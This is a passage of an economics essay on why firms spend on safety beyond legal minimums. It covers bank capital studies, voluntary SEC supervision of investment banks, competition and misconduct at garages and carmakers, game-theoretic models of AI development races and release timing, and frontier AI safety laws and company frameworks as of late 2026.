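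If banks hold extra capital mainly to avoid breaking the rule, banks with riskier assets should hold a larger margin above the minimum. Flannery and Rangan (2008), in *What Caused the Bank Capital Build-up of the 1990s?*, studied the 100 largest American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, from 1986 to 2001. Their 2004 working paper tested this prediction and found no significant relation between risk and the margin in any part of the period. They concede that their risk measure, which is based on share prices, may not capture the accounting losses that would push a bank below the minimum.

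More recent evidence supports the safety-margin explanation better. Juselius, Ponte Marques and Tarashev (2025), in *Banks' regulatory risk tolerance*, followed 17 American and 17 euro-area banks. Between 2016 and mid-2024, banks whose capital fluctuated more tended to aim for a larger margin and to rebuild it faster after a loss. The same banks showed no such clear pattern between 2000 and mid-2008.

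### Lenders who might lose their money

Flannery and Rangan argue that banks held extra capital because their lenders began to worry about losses. In the 1980s large depositors and bondholders often escaped a big bank's failure without serious losses, so they had little reason to care how much capital it held. The 1991 law made such rescues harder, and a 1993 law put depositors ahead of other lenders when a bank failed.

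Suppose a bank borrows $30bn from uninsured lenders, who charge an extra half a percentage point, or $150m a year, because the bank has little capital. If $3bn of extra capital would remove that surcharge and cost $120m a year more than borrowing the same sum, the bank gains $30m a year by holding it. If lenders expect a government rescue, they don't add the surcharge, and the bank saves $120m a year by not holding the extra capital. Large banks also hold extra capital to keep a good credit rating, because other firms will not sign long derivatives contracts with a bank that might fail.

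The data fit this account fairly well. Flannery and Rangan measured a bank's capital as the market value of its shares, as a percentage of that value plus its debts. Before 1994, riskier banks held no more capital than others. Between 1998 and 2001, each extra percentage point of risk (the yearly volatility of a bank's assets) went with about 2.5 points more capital. Among the 20 largest banks, the relation was significant only from 1998 to 2001, perhaps because their lenders took longer to believe that the government would let lenders lose money.

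The average market ratio rose from 8.0 percent in 1986–89 to 17.7 percent in 1998–2001, and retained profits explain less than 3 percent of that rise. Flannery and Rangan attribute most of it to riskier assets and more demanding lenders. They estimate that these two changes alone would have raised the ratio by about 16 points, but that other factors, such as the banks' growth, lowered it by about 6. This makes it hard to say exactly how much lenders contributed.

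A bigger reservation is that the market ratio depends on share prices, which include the profits investors expect in future. Those profits can vanish just when a bank needs them to cover a loss. Banks' book capital, the accounting figure that regulators use, rose much less, from 6.0 to 8.2 percent of assets at the typical bank between 1986 and 2001. Riskier banks did not hold significantly more of it in any part of the period. Flannery and Rangan accept that pressure from supervisors may have contributed too.

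### Banks as ordinary firms

In *The Determinants of Bank Capital Structure*, Gropp and Heider (2010) compared large American and European banks with companies that face no capital rules. They found that the banks chose their mix of capital and debt much as ordinary companies do. Larger banks borrowed more relative to their assets, while more profitable banks and those that paid dividends borrowed less. Banks with riskier assets also borrowed less, whether borrowing was measured using market or book values. These patterns weakened only at banks close to the regulatory minimum. The European Central Bank's article summarises an early version of this work.

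The European Central Bank's results for book capital differ from Flannery and Rangan's, probably because the Bank's estimates compare banks with one another, whereas Flannery and Rangan's also remove the effect of each bank's constant traits. Gropp and Heider found in their final version that such traits explained more about bank capital than anything else did. A constant trait could be a type of business, a cautious owner or an old habit, so the most important influence is also the least understood. If an owner held extra capital out of conviction, that would also appear in the data as a constant trait.

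Gropp and Heider concluded that capital rules were of secondary importance. This holds for the differences between banks, but all the banks in the sample faced much the same minimum, which could not explain those differences even if it had raised capital at every bank. Researchers need a period in which the minimum changed to measure its effect.

### What happened when the minimum rose

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments raised the minimum for the highest-quality capital from about 2 percent of risk-weighted assets to 4.5 percent and added further requirements. The components that Juselius and colleagues list add up to an average increase of about 5 percentage points for the American banks and 9 for the euro-area ones. The banks responded by reducing the capital they voluntarily held above the requirements.

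| | 2000 to mid-2008 | 2016 to mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin above requirements that banks aimed for | 4.59 points | 2.59 points |
| Typical quarterly shock to the margin | 0.60 points | 0.68 points |
| Number of typical shocks, arriving at once, that would exhaust it | About 8 | About 4 |

Total capital still rose, but by about a quarter less than it would have if banks had kept their old margins. The new rules made capital requirements more expensive to meet, but they also made a small breach less dangerous. Before 2008, a bank that fell below the minimum could lose its licence. Under the new system, a bank whose capital falls first uses up the added layers, which mainly limits its dividends and brings closer supervision.

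The size of the cut helps show why banks held the margin. If a bank held it only to avoid breaching the rule, a higher minimum would leave the margin unchanged. If the bank wanted a certain amount of capital for its own reasons, its margin would shrink by one point for each point added to the requirement. The middle firm in the accident model behaves this way, still spending $13.9m when the legal floor rises from $10m to $12m. Juselius and colleagues found that each one-point increase in the requirement went with a cut of about 0.4 points in the margin, which suggests that banks had both motives. But the estimate is based on only 33 banks, and the milder penalties may explain some of the decline.

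### A licence worth protecting

A bank may also hold capital because its owners want to protect its future profits. Economists call the value of those profits the bank's charter value, after the charter, or licence, that allows it to operate. The owners lose that value if the bank fails, just as Klein and Leffler's seller loses the profits on future sales if customers catch it cheating.

Deposit insurance creates the opposite incentive. Suppose a bank has $100m to lend, $95m of it from insured depositors who earn no interest and $5m from its owners. Safe loans would be worth $102m at the end of the year, leaving the owners with $7m. Risky loans would be worth $115m or $85m with equal probability. The owners would keep $20m in the first case and nothing in the second, when the insurer would pay the missing $10m. On average the owners get $10m from the risky loans, $3m more than from the safe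 ones, even though the risky loans are worth $2m less on average, because the insurer bears part of the loss.

Now suppose the owners also lose a charter worth C if the bank fails. The risky loans then cost them C/2 on average, so they choose the safe loans if C is more than $6m. The table shows how the answer changes if the owners put in more of the $100m.

| Owners' capital | Owners' average return from safe loans | From risky loans | Charter value needed to make safe loans the better choice |
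|---|---|---|---|
| $5m | $7m | $10m | More than $6m |
| $10m | $12m | $12.5m | More than $1m |
| $15m | $17m | $15m | None |

Anything that reduces a bank's future profits, such as new competitors, can push it from safe loans to risky ones even if its deposit insurance has not changed. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this idea to explain why American deposit insurance worked well for most of its first 50 years and then ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s. The insurance had always rewarded risk. In Keeley's account, banks limited their risk while a lack of competition kept their charters valuable. As competition reduced that value, they took more risk and held less capital.

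A 1988 working paper of the same title tested the idea on 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986. *Sources of Bank Charter Values* explains that Keeley measured charter value by dividing the market value of a bank's assets by their book value, a ratio that rises when investors expect unusually high profits. As charter values fell, measures of risk rose. But deregulation in those years both let in competitors and allowed banks to take new kinds of risk, so it may explain part of the relation.

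Later studies have given Keeley partial support. Flannery and Rangan cite work by Berger and by Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan that also found that these profits affect capital. In their own data, the quarter of banks with the highest market-to-book ratios had market capital ratios about 0.9 points higher than otherwise similar banks after one year. *Nonlinearity of bank capital and charter values* (Jokipii, 2009) used data from 1986 to 2008 and found that the relation between the two is nonlinear. That is plausible, since in the example charter value matters a great deal to a bank with little capital and makes no difference to one with $15m.

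Much of this evidence has a weakness. A high share price raises both a bank's measured charter value and its market capital ratio, so the two will tend to move together even if managers do nothing. Flannery and Rangan tried to reduce this problem by recording only whether a bank's charter value was in the top quarter. When they used book capital instead of market capital, the effect of charter value disappeared. In the European Central Bank's estimates, the link with book capital was also no longer significant once the analysis allowed for risk. At banks with book capital below 5 percent of assets, a higher market-to-book ratio went with slightly more borrowing.

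The 1990s also fit poorly with a simple version of Keeley's theory, because capital rose even as American governments continued to open banking to competition. But banks became more profitable in those years, with average earnings rising from 8.1 to 14.6 percent of book equity, so their charters may have gained value despite the competition. It seems reasonable to accept that owners with more to lose are more careful, but to doubt how much of the 1980s trouble the loss of charter value explains.

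### Wall Street volunteers for supervision

Each bank decides for itself whether to hold capital above the minimum. American securities firms also twice accepted supervision that the law did not require. Lyon and Maxwell cite one of these agreements, produced by the Derivatives Policy Group in 1995, as an attempt to head off regulation. The group's six members traded derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. They did much of this trading through affiliates outside the jurisdiction of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator of securities markets. Several companies and public bodies had lost heavily on derivatives in 1994, and members of Congress were proposing new laws. The group's framework committed the firms to tighter internal controls, regular reports to regulators and estimates of how much capital their derivatives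 put at risk.

The framework set no minimum for that capital. Congress did not pass the proposed laws, and in 2000 it exempted most privately negotiated derivatives from regulation. The group may have contributed to this, but the November 1994 elections had already produced a congressional majority less inclined to regulate.

Four of the six firms later joined the Consolidated Supervised Entity programme, a more ambitious scheme that the SEC created in 2004. An investment bank in the programme let the SEC supervise its whole group, including affiliates that had no regulator. In return, its broker-dealer, the subsidiary that trades securities, could calculate its required capital by an alternative method. The firms also had reason to join because SEC supervision spared their European operations from European Union oversight, according to SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC's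 Requests For Additional Authority*.

The SEC directly supervised five groups: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. In March 2008 Bear Stearns ran out of lenders, and JP Morgan bought it with financing from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In September Lehman went bankrupt, Merrill agreed to a takeover, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley chose to become bank holding companies, supervised by the Federal Reserve. The SEC closed its supervision programme that month, and its chairman, Christopher Cox, said that "voluntary regulation does not work" (American Banker, *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report*).

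*SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), by the SEC's Office of Inspector General, found that Bear Stearns had met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements and collapsed anyway. SEC staff knew that the firm's mortgage holdings exceeded its internal limits, that its borrowing was high and that its risk managers at times lacked expertise in mortgage securities, but they did not make it cut its holdings or debt. The SEC had admitted Bear Stearns to the programme before finishing its inspection of the firm. The report did not claim that these failures caused the collapse, and SEC managers rejected some of its recommendations.

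In an SEC (2008) statement, Cox blamed the main findings on the law, which gave no agency authority over investment bank holding companies. This is a fair point, since a supervisor has little leverage over firms that can leave. But the inspector general described staff who mostly did not press Bear Stearns at all, which a lack of legal power does not fully explain. Compulsory supervision could miss the same dangers, since Citigroup needed a government rescue in November 2008 even though the Federal Reserve had full legal authority over it.

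### Did the 2004 rule let the investment banks borrow more?

Critics of the programme often say that it let the investment banks borrow recklessly by abolishing a limit on debt. Heavy borrowing is risky because a firm whose assets are 30 times its capital loses all of that capital if the assets fall by 3.3 percent.

The claim is disputed because the old rule, as the inspector general describes it, did not hold every broker-dealer to a 15-to-1 limit. A firm could either keep its debt below 15 times its net capital or hold net capital of at least 2 percent of certain sums, mostly money its customers owed (with a minimum of $250,000). The SEC's defenders say the big firms had used the second test for years. They add that the rule covered only the broker-dealer, not the whole group, and that several of the groups had borrowed more heavily relative to their capital in the late 1990s than in 2006.

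If that is right, the 2004 rule did not remove a debt limit that had been restricting these firms' borrowing. The programme may still have contributed to high borrowing, because the SEC took on responsibility for the whole group without setting any limit on its debt. The inspector general found that staff knew Bear Stearns was highly indebted and made no effort to reduce its debt. Firms had asked for supervision that would satisfy European regulators, and they got it without having to cut their borrowing much.

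### Protecting the bank or protecting the system

Penalties for breaching the rule, higher interest rates and the loss of its licence would all hurt the bank, so they encourage it to protect itself. But its failure can also hurt other banks, their borrowers and taxpayers. When the New York Federal Reserve rescued Bear Stearns to protect the wider financial system, it also spared many of the lenders whose fear of losses was supposed to keep the firm careful.

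A bank's thin capital margin can harm outsiders even when no bank fails. Juselius and colleagues found that after an ordinary loss, banks with thin margins relative to their shocks tended to cut lending by about 0.75 percent over two quarters to rebuild those margins. Banks with more comfortable margins moved towards safer assets without cutting their loans. A bank has little reason to consider the harm to customers who cannot get a loan because its margin is thin.

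Euro-area supervisors try to make large banks take such harm into account by requiring extra capital from those whose failure would damage a country's financial system. They score each bank's importance and apply the requirement above a threshold, so banks just above and just below it are similar except for the rule. Albertazzi, Ponte Marques and colleagues (2025) compared these banks in *The impact of capital requirements on bank capital* to measure the rule's effect. They found that banks met about half of the higher requirement by cutting the voluntary margins they had held to protect themselves, and that banks with more bad loans cut them further.

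## Does competition wear down voluntary safety spending?

Competition cuts the profits that pay for precautions, and it leaves a careless firm with less to lose. This is how Keeley explained the risks that American banks took in the 1980s. Competition also lets customers switch firms, which can raise safety when they leave careless firms and lower it when they leave careful ones.

### Garages, airlines and imports

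Private garages test car exhausts in New York State. A garage that passes a car that should fail breaks the law, but it pleases a customer whose repairs and servicing may be worth thousands of dollars a year. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby had higher pass rates, and each extra competitor up to the sixth raised the rate further. Garages facing more competition were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

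The pattern of results counts against the explanation that areas with many garages have cleaner cars. Cars built before 1996 had to take a tailpipe test, which a mechanic can fake by testing a cleaner car instead, while newer cars came under a computerised check from 2004. Competition raised pass rates most for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, which differences between neighbourhoods would not explain. New garages, which had few customers to begin with, were the most lenient, and garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded least to competition.

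The state fixed the price of a test in this market, so garages could not compete by charging less. Their customers also did not want strict tests, which is unusual, but certifiers and auditors are in the same position whenever the firm they inspect chooses and pays them. Bennett and colleagues note that accountants call the result "audit shopping".

Carmakers show a similar pattern, although few of their buyers were asking for higher emissions. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that found more cheating on emissions where competition was fiercer, as measured by each carmaker's market share and by the number of similar models a buyer could choose instead.

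Both studies concern firms that broke the law, not firms that cut back on extra safety. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) is closer to the question, because airlines can exceed the safety rules. Rose followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines had more accidents and incidents, especially among the smaller carriers. Passengers cannot inspect an airline's maintenance, so an airline short of money can cut maintenance without immediately losing customers. But bad management could also cause both low profits and accidents. And American accident rates kept falling after Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978, so better aircraft and federal safety rules seem to have mattered more than any pressure on profits.

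Caroline Flammer found the opposite effect in *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?* (2015). Large cuts in American import tariffs between 1992 and 2005 exposed some manufacturers to more foreign competition. Firms did not choose the timing, so Flammer could compare exposed firms with others before and after the cuts. The exposed firms increased their social-responsibility efforts. Flammer argues that they wanted to stand out from their foreign rivals, much as the cleaner firm does in Lambertini and Tampieri's model. But social responsibility also includes charity and the treatment of staff, so a firm can do more of it without preventing accidents.

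### What decides the direction

In the accident model, competition can raise or lower safety spending, depending on whether safety wins or loses business. The firm that otherwise spends $13.9m on safety would spend $21.0m if each extra dollar also won it 30 cents in business. If each extra dollar instead lost it 30 cents in business, its best choice would be $8.6m, which is below the legal minimum of $10m, so it would spend only the minimum. A loss of about 21 cents per extra dollar is enough to eliminate its voluntary spending.

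Competition makes both effects larger, because customers can reward or punish a firm only if they can go elsewhere. Its effect on safety depends on whether buyers can see a precaution and want it. Flammer's firms chose efforts that people could see and like. The garages' customers could also see how strict a garage was, but they disliked strictness. Where buyers want safety but cannot see it, as with airline maintenance, competition gives a careful firm no reward and leaves it less money to spend on safety.

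Competition therefore leads to a race to the bottom only if three other conditions hold. First, taking precautions must put a firm at a disadvantage on something that decides who wins, such as price or launch date. Second, much of the harm must fall on outsiders, or on all competitors equally regardless of who caused it. Third, firms must have no reliable way to hold one another to their promises. The first condition did not hold for American nuclear utilities, because their customers could not switch.

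Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first model of such a race between AI developers, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In it, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a certain level of skill and can go faster by skimping on safety. The fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how much that team skimped. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* notes that in this model each team can rationally cut safety even though the result is a high risk of a disaster in which nobody wins. More teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, and so can better information about how far ahead or behind each team is. Three economic models from 2026 add budgets, release dates and paying customers, and they reach different conclusions.

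### Racing for a prize not worth winning

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of intellectual work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. They find that when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

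A much simpler race, with invented numbers, shows why. A firm's chance of winning equals its share of the firms' total spending on speed. The chance of disaster is half the square root of the fraction of its resources that the winner put into speed, so it is 50 percent if the winner put in everything and 25 percent if it put in a quarter. A safe win is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others. In a disaster, every firm loses 200, whoever caused it.

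Suppose there are n firms and one of them spends 1 percent more on speed. Its chance of winning rises by about (n − 1)/n percent. Winning instead of losing is worth 100·(1 − d) to it, where d is the chance of disaster. The 200 does not appear in that figure, because the firm would suffer a disaster under a rival's victory too. But its own victory also becomes more dangerous, by half a percent of d, and a disaster then costs it 300, the lost prize plus the damage. The firm stops adding speed when the gain equals the loss:

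(n − 1)/n · 100·(1 − d) = ½ · 300·d, which gives d = (n − 1)/(2.5n − 1).

| Number of firms | Share of resources spent on speed | Chance of disaster | Expected value of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25% | +25 |
| 3 | 38% | 31% | +8 |
| 4 | 44% | 33% | 0 |
| 5 | 48% | 35% | −4 |
| 10 | 56% | 38% | −13 |

The critical number of firms in this example is four. With five, the winner can expect to be worse off than if nobody had built AGI, but the firms race anyway. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find such a cutoff in their full model. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, Dziuda explains that firms still race because a catastrophe would hit a firm that stayed out just as hard, so it may as well take part and hope to win. In the example, each of the five firms expects about −57 from racing. If one dropped out, the other four would still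 race, and it would expect about −67.

Tan's *The Suicide Region* applies similar reasoning to the United States and China, which are speeding up investment in AGI even though they acknowledge it could be catastrophic. Because a catastrophe would hurt both countries whichever one caused it, fear of it does not affect the decision whether to race.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the cutoff. Below the cutoff, where winning is worth having, firms can use the extra resources to increase both safety and speed, and the risk falls. Above it, the risk rises. A limit on computing power could therefore make a race between two or three firms more dangerous. The simple example cannot show this because it covers only how firms divide their resources, not how much they have.

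In the model, a firm also gains by slowing down if it can prove that it will. Suppose one of the two firms in the example binds itself to spend only 16 percent of its resources on speed instead of 25 percent. Its rival's best reply is to cut its own spending on speed to about 20 percent, because losing to a careful firm is less dangerous. The chance of disaster falls from 25 to 21 percent. The committed firm's expected result rises from −12.5 to −6.3, and its rival's rises from −12.5 to about +0.5.

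Both firms gain, but each would rather the other went first, as with Dawson and Segerson's two polluters. The commitment also has to be irreversible. Once the rival has slowed, the first firm would do best to go back up to about 22 percent, and a rival that expects this has less reason to slow down. A company's own policy is a weak commitment because the company can rewrite it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause.

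A law can bind all firms at once. UChicago Harris quotes Bueno de Mesquita as saying that calls for industry-wide rules need not be seen "solely as acts of public-minded restraint", since common limits relieve each firm of the pressure to keep up. Unlike a firm trying to raise its rivals' costs, a firm with this motive gains even if the rule burdens everyone equally, because it wants its rivals to be slower and safer rather than to lose money.

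In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), Polborn, one of the three economists, had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of firms. In that model, players compete by doing more of an unsafe activity, and passing an unknown threshold threatens the survival of all of them. They all end up at the same level of activity, and the most reckless player determines which levels are possible. The danger comes from having a second competitor, but further competitors make the players less reckless. The model has no fixed pool of resources to divide. Both models imply that a contest is more dangerous than a single developer, but they have opposite implications for whether merging five developers into three would help.

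### Releasing too early, or too late

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) examines one form of voluntary safety spending, delaying a release. Two firms each have a finished AI product that may be unsafe. Each can release its product now, or test it privately for one period and then decide. The first to release keeps the larger share of the market, because its product learns from users' data, its own AI speeds up work on the next version, or customers find switching inconvenient. If the product turns out to be unsafe, the firm withdraws it and pays for only part of the harm.

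Suppose two firms compete in a market that is worth $100m in each of two periods if the product is safe. There is a 20 percent chance that the technology is unsafe, in which case an accident costs $500m in liability, shared between the firms if both have released. The products are so similar that both are safe or both are unsafe. Tests find every fault, and a firm that releases a period early keeps 80 percent of the market. The table gives one firm's expected profit.

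| | Rival waits and tests | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits and tests | $40m | $16m |
| Firm releases now | $44m | $30m |

Releasing now earns each firm more whatever its rival does, so both release and make $30m each. They would have made $40m each if both had waited. They also accept a 20 percent chance of an accident that testing would have prevented.

The general condition for this race, if tests are perfect and both periods count equally, is

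u·L − (1 − u) < (1 − u)·(1 − u + c·u)·(k − ½).

Here, u is the chance that a product is unsafe, L is the liability as a multiple of one period's profit, c is how alike the products are, from 0 to 1, and k is the early firm's later market share. The left side is what a firm expects to lose by releasing an untested product for one period. The right side is the profit it expects from a bigger share afterwards. In the example, the two sides are 0.20 and 0.24, so the firms race.

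If the early firm kept only 60 percent of the market, the right side would be 0.08 and both firms would wait. If it kept 80 percent but the two products' faults were unrelated, the right side would be 0.19. Each firm would then release only if it expected the other to release. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out, and this fear makes races possible under many more conditions. Similar products make a race more likely because they are more often both safe. The firms then have to share the market more often, which makes a head start worth more.

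Similarity has the opposite effect when tests are unreliable. Suppose tests find only 85 percent of unsafe products and a firm that releases first keeps just 55 percent of the market. If a rival releases an almost identical product, a firm can wait and learn for free from the rival's experience whether its own product is safe. It makes $36m by waiting, against $30m by releasing as well. Waiting is also better if the rival waits, because a firm that releases alone makes only $24m, while each makes $26m if both wait. So both firms wait, although each would have made $30m if both had released.

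Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but the firms are too slow only by the standard of their joint profit. In the example, waiting cuts the chance of an accident from 20 percent to under 6 percent. In the model, if an accident would do enormous harm to outsiders and later profits don't count for much more than present ones, society is best off when both firms wait, even though they do so for selfish reasons.

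The two errors also occur at different levels of risk. When liability equals one period's profit, firms race at the lower end of the range that Choi and colleagues study, where the chance that a product is unsafe is just over half. As that chance rises, they tend to wait for each other, and above about 73 percent neither releases early. Firms are therefore most likely to race when a product is probably unsafe but releasing it early still seems worth the risk.

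Choi and colleagues suggest making firms liable for the same fraction of the harm as they receive of the benefit. If consumers gain $2 for every $1 of profit, a firm receives a third of the benefit and should pay for a third of the harm. That would align the firms' joint interest with society's, but measures against first-mover advantage would still be needed to address the race between them. Shavell's point about firms that owe more than they own also applies here. The larger the catastrophe, the less likely any developer is to be able to pay for even a third of it.

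Another important assumption is that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product. This is reasonable for a chatbot that the developer runs on its own servers, but not for an AI model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download, or for an accident that the developer cannot stop by switching the product off. The theoretical model also leaves out spending on safety research, so it can show whether competition makes firms hurry, but not whether it makes them spend less on that research.

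### Business customers who want safer models

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers one provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency faces fines or a damaged reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training to make such accidents rarer. The provider does its training first, then bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies then do their own training and compete for customers.

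Competition raises safety here, at least compared with what the industry would choose if it acted as one. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others. It counts that as a gain, while the industry as a whole does not. Writing m for the number of agencies and γ for how interchangeable their services are, from 0 to 1, a cut in accident costs is worth

(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ)

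times as much to the agency that makes it as to the whole industry. With five agencies and γ at one half, that is 2.3 times. If doubling the training data halves the cost of accidents, each agency's model then gets about 53 percent more safety training than would maximise the industry's profit.

More competition can still reduce total safety, because each new agency also leaves the others with fewer customers and so less to gain from preventing accidents. In the same example, going from two agencies to five cuts the safety training behind each agency's model by about 17 percent, if the provider does little of its own. If there are many agencies, the provider may do all the training itself, since the work benefits all of them. Beyond that point, adding agencies raises safety again.

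The provider does too little of the work because it captures only part of the value. If it gets half of the gains from each bargain and charges a flat subscription, and if quadrupling its general safety training data doubles their value to an agency, it will collect a quarter as much of these data as would be best for the industry. But as long as the agencies do some training themselves, they make up the whole shortfall, so users get models that are just as safe. Money is wasted because every agency pays separately for work that the provider could have done once.

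Tsoy finds that the number of providers makes little difference to safety investment. When there are several, the agencies can threaten to switch, which lowers fees without changing how much safety is worth paying for. Dividing existing liability differently between the provider and the agencies doesn't change safety investment either, because a provider that has to pay for accidents charges more. Adding liability beyond what the agencies already face raises safety if training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it mainly makes the business smaller and less profitable, which weakens the incentive to invest.

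These results depend on the kind of accident. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers errors that become steadily rarer with more training data, such as toxic language or unqualified advice. These errors harm the agency directly, so it will pay to avoid them. It has no such reason to pay for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a biological weapon, since the victims would not blame the agency and most would not be its customers. Providers in Tsoy's economic model also gain nothing by being first, so they have no reason to race.

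### Comparing the models

| Model | What safety is | Who bears the harm | What competition does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Resources not spent on speed | Every firm, whoever caused it, and society | More firms shift resources to speed |
| Polborn | Less of an unsafe activity | Every competitor | A second competitor creates the danger, and further ones reduce it |
| Choi and colleagues | Delay for testing | Mostly society, partly the firm that released | Early release, or waiting for a rival to go first |
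| Tsoy | Extra training against everyday errors | Mainly the business that uses the model | More safety than the industry as a whole would choose, but sometimes less in total |

The models differ for much the same reasons as the markets. Safety helps Tsoy's agencies compete, as it does Flammer's manufacturers. In the race models, safety slows a firm down, and there are no customers who would pay for it. A frontier AI developer is in both positions, because it sells today's model to businesses while racing to build the next one. Competition could therefore push it to spend more on preventing errors its customers notice and less on slow tests for severe dangers they never see. Its total safety budget might grow while the part that protects outsiders shrank.

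Much of this can be measured. The share of customers a developer keeps after a rival releases an equally good model should indicate the size of the first-mover advantage. Choi and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. Users' data may improve a product, but this gives less of an advantage if rivals can get similar data or if learning soon levels off. They also say that a lab with better AI can build its next model faster, and cite Google's 2024 report that AI was generating more than a quarter of its new code. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so this advantage has probably grown.

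Researchers could measure how alike the products are by checking whether the same attacks and mistakes affect different developers' models. They could measure the quality of testing by comparing the problems developers found before a release with those that appeared after it. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use. In Choi and colleagues' model, worse tests make early release more attractive because a firm learns less by waiting.

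The split between speed and safety is harder to measure, even with access to a developer's accounts. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and easier to sell, so the spending could reasonably be classified either way. Computing time spent on tests for severe dangers, or the number of weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, would be cleaner measures. If Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right, the share of resources going to safety should fall as more developers reach the frontier.

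Nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe, the value of reaching AGI first or the loss a developer's owners would feel if the world suffered a disaster. Without these figures, economists cannot say whether the industry has passed the critical number of firms. In the simple example, that number is four if each firm's loss from a disaster is twice the value of the prize, and below three if the loss is four times the prize. If the loss is no greater than the prize, there is no critical number, and winning stays worthwhile however many firms join the race.

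## What do frontier AI companies do for safety beyond the law?

Frontier AI developers have faced specific legal safety requirements only since 2025, and many of these oblige them to write their own safety rules and follow them. This makes it harder than in chemicals or banking to tell which safety spending is voluntary.

### The legal floor in December 2026

The United States has no federal statute on the safety of frontier models, although several bills are before Congress. American developers must instead follow the laws of individual states and, if they sell in Europe, those of the European Union.

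The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine developers that break it. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Developers must test these models for severe dangers, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. One way to meet these duties is to follow a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign it must sort each severe risk into tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Meta refused to sign, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security.

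California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1m per violation. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027.

The Californian fine is small for companies of this size. OpenAI's revenue was $6.7bn in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (刘, 2026, *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). At that rate, OpenAI takes in $1m about every 20 minutes. The maximum European fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, which for OpenAI would be about $800m.

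None of these laws sets a maximum level of risk or requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. They mostly regulate procedure, as the chemical industry's Responsible Care codes did. Unlike those codes, the Californian law requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so a company that breaks a promise in that document breaks the law.

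This gives a developer a reason to promise less, as the lawyers of some Canadian chemical firms recognised. One solution is to keep the legally required document separate from the more ambitious one. Anthropic (2026) says that it meets the new legal requirements through public documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI also has two documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risk management, incident reporting and advice from outside experts, and the Preparedness Framework sets the danger levels at which the company must add safeguards.

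Since 2023, Chinese law has generally required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering generative AI to the public. This is stricter than American law, but the assessment is mainly about what a chatbot might tell its users, such as politically forbidden content, and much less about whether the model could help somebody build a weapon.

### What the companies have promised

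A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing its models for severe dangers and responding to them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. METR found that twelve developers had published a framework by December 2025. None of the twelve was Chinese, although Zhipu, a Beijing developer now called Z.ai, had signed the Seoul commitments.

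The frameworks require safeguards when a model reaches specified levels of capability. Under OpenAI's framework, the company may not release a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model still in development reaches the "Critical" level, the company must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. For biological weapons, a model is High if it could help a novice make a known biological threat, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous one.

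METR's comparison shows how much the promises differed.

| Developer | Dangers covered | Conditions for halting a release | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (policy since replaced) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Yes | Yes |
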